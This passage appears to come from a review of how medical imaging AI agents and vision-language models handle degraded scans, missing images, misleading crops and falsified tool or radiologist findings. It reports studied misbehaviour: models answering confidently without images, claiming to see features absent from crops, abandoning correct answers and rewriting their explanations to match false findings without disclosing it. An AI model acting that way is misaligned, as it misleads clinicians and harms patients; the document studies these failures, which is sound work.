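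The correction needs no retraining. It uses the model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers, which represents a grainy CT differently from a clean one. The researchers ran pairs of clean and damaged images through the encoder and grouped the results into clusters for each type of damage. For a new image, the method finds the nearest cluster at each layer, and a majority vote across layers decides what type of damage is present. It then adjusts the image's representation f at each layer to

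f′ = f + 0.05p,

where p points from the damaged examples towards the clean ones.

This method recovers most of the loss from movement but only about a quarter of the loss from aliasing and from both CT artefacts. It also needs examples of each type of damage in advance. The test images had the same simulated artefacts as those examples, so the method may work less well on faults from a real scanner.

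RobustMed-Bench also alters the questions. Typing errors lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but an unrelated sentence next to the question lowered it by 17, more than any image artefact except aliasing. Having several copies of the model clean up the question recovered 12.7 of those points.

Artefacts seem to reduce a model's accuracy more when it has to locate something than when it answers questions. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma to draw boxes and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. Artefacts cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 65.4% to 22.3%, but lowered the original model's accuracy on medical questions by only 3.1 points. If an agent uses such a model as its grounding tool, a poor scan could lead to a misplaced box even when the agent could have answered correctly from the whole image. Part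 of the difference may come from the fine-tuning, which used LoRA, the method that generalised worst in the MedSAM experiments.

Cui and colleagues also report that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 36.1 points on the medical questions, while the other four models lost fewer than 8. That doesn't fit their finding that the most damaging artefacts lowered accuracy by about 8 points. If all five models counted equally, Gemini's loss alone would bring the average loss across artefacts to more than 7 points, and the other models' losses would raise it above 10. Either the 8-point figure excludes Gemini or one of the numbers is wrong.

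### Unusable scans and misplaced confidence

When an artefact makes a scan unreadable, a model should say so. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested did this for only 19.4% of the unreadable MRI images, 12.8% of the OCT images and 11.5% of the X-rays. The best model on MRI, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged 94.5% of images with strong noise but none with strong rotation.

The prompt format greatly affected how often a model flagged unusable images. In one MRI test, a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of them when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A template that permits only those two answers has no option for reporting a bad scan. This matters for agents because their tools often return results in fixed categories.

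Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, tested 40 models on 24,894 questions, with 18 types of degradation and seven types of imaging. Three radiologists set the severity levels so that a diagnosis remained possible, and removed cases where the damage had destroyed the evidence. To measure confidence, the researchers asked each question several times and calculated

C = 1 − H/log K,

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. C is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they are spread evenly over the options.

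Accuracy fell as the images got worse, but confidence stayed high. If a blurred CT leads a model to answer "no lesion" all ten times, C is 1 even if the lesion is still visible. Asking an agent the same question repeatedly can catch some unstable answers, but it won't reliably reveal that the scan was too poor for the model to read. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) directly tests how well 16 models judge image quality.

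### Exam questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran six stress tests on general-purpose VLMs without tools. They first removed the images from multiple-choice questions in two benchmarks, NEJM and JAMA, which pair short clinical descriptions with medical images. They then repeated the test on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text alone. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the six models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% on both full benchmarks even with the images.

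| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 46.3 | 3.4 |

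The text of many JAMA questions contains enough information to answer them, so the models' high scores without images are not a fault. By contrast, a typical question among the 175 selected asks "What is the diagnosis?" and lists five diseases, so guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5 got 37.7%. If it could answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guessed the rest, then k + 0.2(1 − k) = 0.377, so k ≈ 22%.

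A right answer to one of these questions without the image is a failure because nothing about the patient supports it. GPT-5 correctly chose dermatomyositis for one question, but it would presumably have given the same answer if the missing photograph had shown lichen planus, another of the options. In a clinic, the answer would also hide that the image hadn't loaded. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is safer. The test may exaggerate how readily the other models guess, since every prompt told them to reply only with one of the options.

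Two further tests changed the answer options of the same 175 questions. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points without the images and raised it by 4.6 points with the images. These are net changes of ten and eight questions, so chance could explain much of both.

Replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions raised GPT-5's accuracy with the images from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new options were easier to rule out. Without the images, the same change lowered its accuracy from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. If GPT-5 had worked out the answers from the questions' wording, unrelated options should have made the task easier. Its original advantage over guessing without the images must have come from the original set of options, perhaps because it had seen these questions in training.

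Gu and colleagues also ran this test with one wrong option replaced by "Unknown", the best answer when the image is missing. GPT-5 instead chose the original answer more often, and its score rose to 42.9%. o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%, although the researchers describe the rise as consistent across models.

In the fifth test, the researchers took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different option, which changed the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to link particular images with particular answers. But a model that always kept its old answer would have scored zero, so the models were using the new images much of the time.

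In two of the published examples, five models gave a total of 30 answers to swapped images. Fifteen answers matched the new image, five repeated the original answer, and ten named a third disease. In these examples, misreading the new image was a more common error than ignoring it. The researchers found the replacements through an image search and acknowledge that some may have been harder to read than the originals.

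The last test asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. When the researchers read the explanations, they found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, and that some explanations built on an early misreading. A convincing description of a scan is therefore weak evidence that the model used the scan.

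Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a single robustness score, which has a serious flaw. One part of the score penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, so a model that ignored every image would get full marks on that part. The next part does the opposite and penalises a model for scoring above chance without the image. GPT-4o does worse than GPT-5 on the first of these parts and better on the second, partly because GPT-4o refuses to guess.

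### Does a returned crop affect the answer?

An agent that zooms in gets a new, cropped image partway through its reasoning, so removing the original image can't show whether the agent uses the crop. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether six general-purpose models use such crops. These models crop and enlarge parts of photographs, much as Ophiuchus does with medical images.

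They distinguish three ways in which the input can lead to an answer:

- The direct path runs from the original image and question to the answer, with no tool involved.
- The path through the crop starts with a tool call, which returns a crop whose content then influences the answer.
- The shortcut runs from the tool call straight to the answer. Having written "let me zoom in on the glove to confirm that it is rubber", the model may become more confident in "rubber" whatever the crop shows.

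To separate the crop's contribution from the shortcut, Wang and colleagues define a measure called Visual Evidence Gain (VEG). They first calculate the gap g, which is the model's probability for the correct option minus its probability for the most likely wrong one. They measure g before the call, after the real crop, and after a crop of the same size from a random place in the same image. The VEG is

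VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random.

Suppose an agent is choosing among four findings on an X-ray. Before zooming in, it gives the correct finding a probability of 0.45 and the best wrong one 0.35, so the gap g is 0.10. With the real crop, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, so g is 0.70. With a random crop, they are 0.55 and 0.25, so g is 0.30. The real crop raised g by 0.60 and the random crop raised it by 0.20, so the VEG is 0.40. A third of the apparent benefit therefore didn't depend on what the real crop showed.

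DeepEyes kept almost all of the benefit when its crops were random. On V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in photographs, its calls raised the gap by an average of 0.412 with real crops and 0.359 with random ones. The difference, its VEG, was only 0.053. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.200 with real crops and 0.001 with random ones, so nearly all of its gain depended on the real crops. But 64% of its calls came when the gap was already above 0.95 and a crop could hardly help. On the remaining calls, its average VEG was 0.55.

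Some of the gain from random crops may come from how the gain is measured. For the first measurement, the researchers insert an answer marker where the model was about to call a tool, which may make its probabilities less decisive. This doesn't bias the VEG, because the text before the marker is the same for the real and random crops.

### Why some models collapse with random crops

Wang and colleagues also replaced every returned crop in complete runs limited to 12 tool calls. The table gives percentage accuracy on V*. In the "forced answer" column, a model that reached the limit had to answer immediately.

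| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Black crops | Runs that hit the limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 82.9 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 81.7 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 83.8 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 59.2% |
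| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 13.6 | 84.8% |

With random crops, DeepEyes gained 0.5 points of accuracy, while Mini-o3 lost 64.2. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested and tried again. Its average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question, and it usually reached the limit without answering. DeepEyes looks far more robust on accuracy alone, but the runs suggest that a large drop can also mean that a model detected the bad evidence and failed to stop retrying.

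Forcing an answer recovered most of the loss for the two Qwen models but only 13 points for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues take the remaining loss as a sign that useful evidence was missing, but the wrong crops must also have done harm, as they did with Meissa. Real crops raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by only 6.9 points over answering without tools. With random crops and a forced answer, it scored 18.1 points lower than with real crops, which is worse than it did without tools.

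DeepEyes's stable score is less reassuring than it looks. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced DeepEyes's first crop with one that didn't contain the object in question. DeepEyes still claimed to see the object in 98.8% of cases, and Pixel Reasoner did so in 56.9%. A third model, CodeV, made the opposite mistake and denied seeing the object in 87.9% of crops that did contain it.

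DeepEyes could still answer correctly because the original photograph was usually enough. A medical agent that did the same might give the right diagnosis but cite an enlarged patch of healthy lung as proof, and a clinician who checked the crop would find nothing abnormal.

Replacing Thyme's crops lowered its score only slightly because it called a tool, on average, only once in ten questions.

Zhao and colleagues trace the false claims to training questions that a model can answer without zooming in. The training rewarded correct answers whether or not the model had read the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy on V* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while false claims about crops without the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about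 two other models. Most of the improvement came from answering better without tools, and training mainly reduced the errors that tools caused rather than teaching the models to use tools to correct their mistakes.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained a model mainly on questions where the correct crop improves the current model's accuracy. The trained model correctly recognised whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the model it started from, so reading the crops faithfully did not reduce accuracy.

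### Do the returned pixels matter?

Two other studies of general-purpose models reach opposite conclusions about this. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples of tool use. One version received real crops. The other made the same kind of calls but, in both training and testing, received only a note that the image had been skipped. Across six benchmarks, the version without crops scored 1.4 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that the useful part of a call is its text, which specifies where to look and what to look for.

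*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes such as street views, bookcases and maps. In 99% of them, the relevant region covers no more than 1% of the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16.3% correctly without tools, 56.0% with crops of the image, and 12.0% when black images replaced the crops.

The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. VisualNeedle includes only questions whose answers are hard to see in the full image, so a crop provides information the model doesn't otherwise have. On V*, where the full image is often enough, the same Gemini model scored 97.4% with real crops and 84.3% with black ones, and all nine models tested kept at least 75.9% with black crops. Shao and colleagues used V* and similar benchmarks, and they limit their claim to current benchmarks of this kind.

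The comparison also has a weak baseline. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly without tools, averaged 73.9% on the six benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the version trained with crops and 71.2% for the version trained without them. Removing the crops did no harm in a setting where training the model to use tools hadn't helped.

Models also differ in how well they search an image. On VisualNeedle, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 39.7 points from an average of 3.7 crops per question. GPT-5.4 gained 16.9 points from 11.1 crops, and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 3.1 points from 1.6. If a model rarely finds the right region, replacing its crops with black images can do little to lower its score.

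Shao and colleagues raise a fair objection to tests like VisualNeedle's. A model trained with real crops may do badly with black ones because it has never seen them, not because it needs the missing information. This could explain why Gemini scored 4.3 points lower with black crops than without tools, but not why it scored 39.7 points higher with real crops than without tools.

None of these tests used medical images. A large effusion is visible in the whole X-ray, so a question about it may be similar to one from V*. Searching a huge pathology slide for a few abnormal cells is closer to VisualNeedle. If this comparison holds, the same medical agent could do about as well with blank crops on the effusion question but need real crops for the slide search.

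### Blank and random images ask different questions

Blank and random images test different abilities, because a blank image removes evidence while a random one supplies false evidence. A black rectangle is easy to recognise as a fault, but the agent has to compare a random image with the original scan or with its own request to reject it. A crop of healthy lung from the wrong side looks normal, and an agent that relies on it may conclude that there is no fluid.

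Qwen3-VL-8B scored much higher on V* with black crops (61.8%) than with random ones (30.4%). In one run, it attributed the black crop to a technical problem and answered correctly from the original photograph. Meissa also did better with blank images than with random ones. Mini-o3 did worse with black crops (13.6%) than with random ones (23.6%), but it hit the call limit in 84.8% of runs in both conditions, so these scores mostly reflect its failure to stop.

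The type of random image also affects the score. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 38.2% with random crops and 48.7% with noise, although its random-crop score ranged from 38.2% to 46.1% when Wang and colleagues repeated the test.

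## What happens when a tool's report is incomplete, contradictory or false?

An agent can check a misleading crop against the original scan, but it often has much less evidence for checking a written report, and false reports usually read like true ones. The broadest measurements of how agents handle bad reports come from ToolRobustBench, in which Zheng and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on everyday software tasks without images.

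### Which part of a tool call is most fragile?

Each ToolRobustBench task needs one tool call. In one task, the user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro, and the correct tool returns a 9-kilometre route that takes 22 minutes. The researchers made 14 types of change, at three strengths, across the benchmark's four entry points. The table shows the average share of tasks the models completed.

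| What changed | What this could mean in the route task | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.979 |
| Tool descriptions | The route tool has a code name, or its description resembles that of the travel-time tool | 0.918 |
| User's request | The user only implies the destination, or mentions a second goal | 0.773 |
| Running environment | The call times out after returning part of the route | 0.688 |
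| Returned output | The distance is missing, or an old route appears beside the new one | 0.455 |

No model scored above 0.57 with altered tool outputs. Missing evidence was the hardest change, with a mean success of 0.142. Success was 0.460 when only the output's structure changed, such as when fields were renamed. The average across all four types of change implies about 0.61 for the other two, false values and competing results, so deleting information did more damage than falsifying it.

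The scoring partly explains this. A model had to return the original result even when the output no longer contained all of it, so a model that reported that the result couldn't be determined would presumably have failed. A human annotator who reviewed 60 outputs with missing evidence also found some of them impossible to recover. The annotator judged the answer at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases, 14 of the 20 medium ones and 7 of the 20 heavy ones. The seven models together solved one of the benchmark's 48 heavy cases. Zheng and colleagues compare the annotator's overall rate of 68.3% with the best model's 27.8%, but the human figure includes partial recoveries, while the models had to get the whole result right.

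The researchers also combined changes in pairs, such as a request with conflicting instructions followed by an output with competing results. At medium strength, mean success over five pairs was 0.448, compared with 0.621 for the more harmful change in each pair on its own. At heavy strength, the corresponding figures were 0.200 and 0.292.

An agent that faces two unrelated problems has to get past both, so it will fail more often than with either one alone. Based on the published averages, unrelated problems would give a success rate of roughly 0.56 at medium strength and 0.22 at heavy strength. Only the medium result is clearly lower than that, so only the medium result is evidence that the changes made each other worse.

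For medical agents, the closest equivalent is a benchmark of tasks on electronic patient records, again without images. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added faults such as an outdated test result, another patient's data or a server error, and tested nine configurations of open models. Each configuration failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests with faults, counting only tasks it could solve without them.

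An agent sometimes can't tell from a tool's message alone how to respond. In one of these faults, the agent tries to add an entry to a patient's record, and the server replies that the outcome is unknown. The server had saved the entry in 60 tests and hadn't in another 60, but the message was identical, so the agent had to check the record again to know whether to retry. When Qwen3-8B followed a rule to retry after errors, it created duplicates in 51 of the 60 tests where the entry already existed, compared with 5 without the rule. In a hospital, a duplicate could mean a second order for the same drug.

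### A false finding after a correct answer

None of those tests shows what happens when an agent has already read a scan correctly and then receives a false report. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, tested this with tool-using agents that ran on four Claude models. They drew 20 yes-or-no questions at random from VQA-RAD, and each test had three steps:

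1. The agent sees the image and the question but has no analysis tool. It submits an answer, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason.
2. The agent receives a finding that contradicts the correct answer. In one version, it calls an image-analysis tool, which returns the finding as structured data. In the other, the user's message quotes the finding and attributes it to a radiologist.
3. The agent answers again.

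The agent never learns that the finding might be false. The outcome measure is the commission error rate, the share of correct first answers that the agent abandons.

| Model | Correct first answers | Given up after the tool's finding | Given up after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
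| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the difference between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a correction for testing four models. But the rates themselves are very uncertain. Opus 5 made one error in 13 cases with tool findings, so its true error rate there could be as high as 36%. Roy and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and had planned to use 251 questions.

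They also report that the models with the highest accuracy at step 1 abandoned the most answers in favor of the tool's. The numbers behind this claim are doubtful. Sonnet 4.6's reported accuracy of 82.4% matches 14 correct answers out of 17, yet the researchers mention missing cases only for Opus 5. If Sonnet 4.6 answered all 20 questions, its accuracy was 70% and the pattern disappears.

The experiment can't show that the agents trusted a radiologist more than a machine. The machine findings all arrived as data that the agent had requested, while the radiologists' findings all arrived as prose in the user's message. The agents may have deferred to the radiologist because of the radiologist's authority, because the user had written the finding, or because it was in prose rather than structured data. To separate these explanations, a tester would also have to put a machine's finding in the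 user's message and have a tool return a radiologist's finding.

The two versions also differ in that the agent always sees a false finding in the user's message, but sees one in the tool's report only if it calls the tool. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, and the main analysis counts the other seven as successful resistance. Its error rate was 20.0% across all 15 cases, but 37.5% across the eight in which it saw the false finding.

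Opus 5 called the tool, but in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool returned a true or a false finding. Haiku 4.5 did so in 4 of 20 cases. Opus 5's low error rate may therefore come from relying little on the tool's findings, which would also limit how much it benefits from correct ones.

### Was it wrong to change the answer?

Giving up a correct answer isn't always unreasonable. Suppose an agent gets 75% of such questions right, a radiologist gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the radiologist is right with probability

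(0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) ≈ 0.86.

To be right as often as possible, an agent should usually switch its answer. Roy and colleagues knew that the finding was false, but their agents could have detected this only by reading the image better than they normally do.

The agents' explanations are harder to defend. On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed. After receiving the radiologist's false finding, it described them as flattened and said this agreed with the radiologist. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and condition that had commission errors, an AI judge found no explanations that mentioned a disagreement with the false finding. A clinician who read only the final explanation would think the agent had seen the finding for itself.

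VLMs without tools also readily abandon correct answers when a user contradicts them. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user dispute correct answers to VQA-RAD questions for up to ten messages. In half the conversations, the user also attached a picture of a fabricated prescription with the wrong diagnosis. Across all conversations, four open VLMs gave up 80.1% of 6,488 correct answers, most of them after the first message.

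The prescription had opposite effects on different models. When the user claimed no special authority, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. When the user cited specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 77.7% without it and 50.9% with it. The document was crude, with placeholder names, which may have made the newer model less likely to accept the user's claim. These opposite effects are a reason not to generalise from four Claude models to other agents. Still, deference to authority is common among medical VLMs. In *EchoBench* (2025), hints that cited an authority were among those that most often changed the models' answers.

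### One wrong output among several

A clinical agent often receives several tool outputs at once, and some may be right while others are wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who described the eye-screening tool that traces the wrong contour, gave Qwen3-VL-8B the outputs of three such tools for each of 400 photographs. They counted an output as wrong if its ratio differed from the true ratio by more than 0.10. The model classified 83% of the eyes correctly when all three outputs were right, 61% when one was wrong, and fewer than half when two or three were wrong.

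Harder photographs can't explain most of this fall. When the researchers filtered the tools' outputs first, the model's accuracy stayed within 7 points of its accuracy without tools, no matter how many outputs were wrong. Its advantage over the same model with unfiltered outputs grew to 36 points.

Adding the three tools' outputs changed the answer from correct to wrong for 178 photographs, 44.5% of the total. Balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, fell only from 0.636 to 0.627, so under that weighting the outputs must have corrected almost as many errors as they caused. As with reworded questions, most of the changes don't show up in the average.

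The filter is a second copy of the same model. It compares each output with the photograph, without seeing the answering model's reasoning, and passes on only the outputs it accepts. For eyes with glaucoma, it passed on 87% of the correct outputs and 19% of the wrong ones. For healthy eyes, the figures were 76% and 22%.

Filtering raised balanced accuracy to 0.730. Passing on the same number of randomly chosen outputs gave 0.637, so the benefit came from which outputs the filter chose, not from passing on fewer of them. When the answering model called the tools and judged their outputs itself, it scored 0.606, which was worse than with no tools. On chest X-rays, where most tool outputs were useful, the filter made little difference (0.837 against 0.821).

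### Choosing between tools that disagree

Some agents respond to a conflict by looking for more evidence. *CXRAgent* (2025) compares each tool's conclusion with the X-ray and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is low, the agent calls another tool that does the same job but has a different architecture. A different architecture helps because similar tools are more likely to make the same mistake.

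When tools disagree, more evidence doesn't help if it is weak. In an example from *RadAgents* (2025), a separate system from RadAgent, the agent had to decide whether the trachea (windpipe) was in the midline. A rule based on the centre of the segmented trachea indicated that it was, but a tool that answers questions about images reported a shift to the right. The agent retrieved three similar cases from other patients, found that the trachea had shifted right in two of them, and concluded with high confidence that it had done so in this patient too.

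Other patients' X-rays are weak evidence of where this patient's trachea is. The agent also decided that the rule had failed because the patient was turned slightly, but turning can make a normal trachea look shifted, in which case the other tool was wrong.

Another approach is to train the agent to recognise which tool is more reliable for which questions. Huai and colleagues did this with TEA-CXA, an agent with two tools for answering questions about chest X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, plus 0.1 for an answer in the required format and 0.1 for correctly formatted tool calls.

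During training, the agent makes several attempts at the same question. If the tools disagree, it is instructed to pick one at random, so some attempts follow MedGemma and others follow Lingshu. Training then makes attempts with an above-average reward more likely. If following MedGemma usually brings a higher reward on questions about the position of a tube, for example, the agent gradually learns to follow it on those questions.

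When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, TEA-CXA chose the correct output 63.8% of the time. MedRAX's method, with the same central model and tools but no such training, did so 57.5% of the time. The published percentages imply 174 such conflicts, so TEA-CXA's lead is about 11 questions, and some of it could be due to chance. On the OpenI dataset, which had more than two-thirds of the conflicts, the two methods were almost equal (56.3% against 55.5%).

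An agent that always followed Lingshu, the better tool, would have been correct in about 56% of the 174 conflicts. This estimate comes from the tools' scores on all 618 questions, of which Lingshu alone got about 434 right and MedGemma about 412. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference, so Lingshu must have been right in 22 more conflicts than MedGemma, or 98 against 76. MedRAX's method did hardly better than always following Lingshu, while TEA-CXA seemed to learn when to prefer the weaker tool.

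TEA-CXA's overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 69.6% for MedRAX's method. That is 26 more correct answers, so over half of the improvement came from questions where the tools agreed or were both wrong. Better choices between tools can't explain that part of the improvement, so perhaps the training also taught the agent to read the X-rays better.

### Rewarding an agent for overruling the majority

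With more than two tools, an agent can follow the majority, but the majority is sometimes wrong. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained an agent to recognise such cases with a method called CSRL. The agent has six tools that detect diseases on chest X-rays, and it outputs a probability p that a given disease is present. The truth y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

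R = 1 − (p − y)² + override + format.

The override term is +0.1 if the agent is right and most of the tools it called are wrong, −0.1 if the agent is wrong and most of the tools are right, and 0 otherwise. The format term is 0.1 if the agent follows the output rules.

Suppose an X-ray shows an effusion, but four of the six tools miss it. If the agent follows the majority and outputs 0.3, its reward is 1 − 0.49 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.61. If it overrules the majority and outputs 0.7, its reward is 1 − 0.09 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.11. The override term accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5 difference, and the other 0.4 comes from the smaller squared error.

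This may be why the override term had only a small effect. Removing it lowered average accuracy on three datasets from 0.778 to 0.768. The choice of training examples mattered more. CSRL favours cases where about half the tools are right, because the agent learns little about choosing between tools when they are all right or all wrong. Without this preference, accuracy fell to 0.756.

Across six datasets, CSRL's average accuracy was 0.822, compared with 0.776 for a majority vote and 0.747 for the best single tool. Its largest gain over the majority vote was 9.3 points on CheXpert, one of the two datasets that supplied its training examples. On the four datasets not used for training, the gain averaged 3.6 points and ranged from 0.1 to 5.9.

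TEA-CXA and CSRL both learned from the mistakes their tools ordinarily make. Neither paper tested what happens if a normally reliable tool starts returning false findings, for instance after a faulty update. An agent that has learned to trust the tool could then do worse than one without that training.

### A misleading hint from the user

*RadAgent* describes a test in which the user gave the false information. The researchers took 1,000 chest CT scans and added a hint about one finding to each request for a report. If a scan showed no calcium in the artery walls, the hint might be "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." When the hint was false, RadAgent kept 83.7% of the conclusions it had got right without a hint, which is its robustness score. CT-Chat, a VLM, scored 58.9%.

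CT-Chat is also one of RadAgent's tools and writes the first draft of its report, so the same VLM gave better results as part of the agent than on its own. The researchers credit the tool outputs, which give the agent evidence against the hint. RadAgent may also do better because it writes its own requests to its tools and can leave the hint out, so CT-Chat may never receive it.

RadAgent's central model reads only text, so it gets all its information about the scan from its tools. The test didn't include false tool reports, which such an agent could accept even if it resists a user's false hints. The 83.7% figure also has no baseline for chance, even though RadAgent ran at a setting that makes its output vary.

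When a hint changed one of RadAgent's conclusions to match it, the agent's report or record of steps disclosed the hint's influence in 37.0% of cases. CT-Chat's reports never disclosed it. The comparison is a little unfair to CT-Chat, which produces only a finished report, where a comment about the user's hint would be out of place. But even a clinician who read RadAgent's full record of steps would find no sign of the hint's influence in nearly two-thirds of these cases.

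### Does it help to tell an agent to verify?

An instruction in the agent's prompt is the easiest safeguard to add. RadAgent's prompt warns that individual tools may make mistakes and tells the agent to double-check findings with other tools and settle contradictions by majority. The researchers didn't measure the instruction's effect.

Roy and colleagues repeated the test with the false tool finding, this time telling the agents to verify automated findings against the image. The commission error rate fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 stayed at 7.7%. None of the decreases was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also didn't try the instruction with true findings, so it is unclear whether the agents became better at telling true findings from false ones or just less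 willing to accept anything from the tool.

Zhan and colleagues had far more data for their patient-record agents, with 806 faulted tests for each combination of model and safeguard. They compared a written checklist with MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and does the checking automatically. MedGuard rereads records from the authoritative source, confirms they belong to the right patient, and checks for a new entry before retrying a save that may not have worked. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the agent finished the task correctly without making a forbidden change to the record.

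| Model | No safeguard | Written checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8 | 51.2 | 71.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0 | 59.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0 | 69.4 | 92.2 |

The checklist helped only Ministral, while MedGuard helped all three. For a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist.

These results probably overstate how well MedGuard works, because the same team designed the faults and the checks. On questions from a different set of patient records, MedGuard wasn't clearly better than the checklist for any of the four models. When a saved entry was temporarily invisible to the check, all four models failed every one of 60 tests. Automatic checks can also make an agent more dangerous while raising its success rate. With MedGuard, Phi-4-mini's success rate on faulted tests rose from 6.7% to 14.1%, but the number of tests with forbidden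 changes to the record rose from 22 to 71 out of 202.

MedGuard can check against authoritative records, but an agent verifying a finding on a scan usually has only the image and its own ability to read it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues asked six VLMs without tools to check answers to medical image questions. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was their own rather than another model's.

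When the model's first answer was wrong, hiding it and asking the model to solve the question again produced the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Repeated checking was no better. After five rounds of checking and revising, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model.

A narrower check worked better. If a model first says an effusion is on the right and a fresh attempt puts it on the left, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung base has fluid around it. A fresh copy answers that question from the image without seeing either earlier answer, and the original answer stands only if the observation supports it. When Jin and colleagues tested this, the check caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The filter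 for glaucoma tools has a similar advantage because it can compare a traced contour with the photograph instead of judging the whole diagnosis.

A model can catch false information and still end with the wrong answer. In 915 conversations, the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested rejected the fabricated prescription in words while still giving the correct answer. In 40% of these, they later switched to the wrong answer. Sometimes a model stated that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, then adopted the prescription's diagnosis in the same reply.

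Warning the models in their instructions that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect real care had mixed effects. When the user cited specialists but attached no document, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 47.3% of its correct answers with the warning, down from 77.8% without it. But when the user claimed no authority and attached the prescription, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 99.6% with the warning, up from 89.4%.

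## Are text-based teams of agents more stable than tool chains that work on images?

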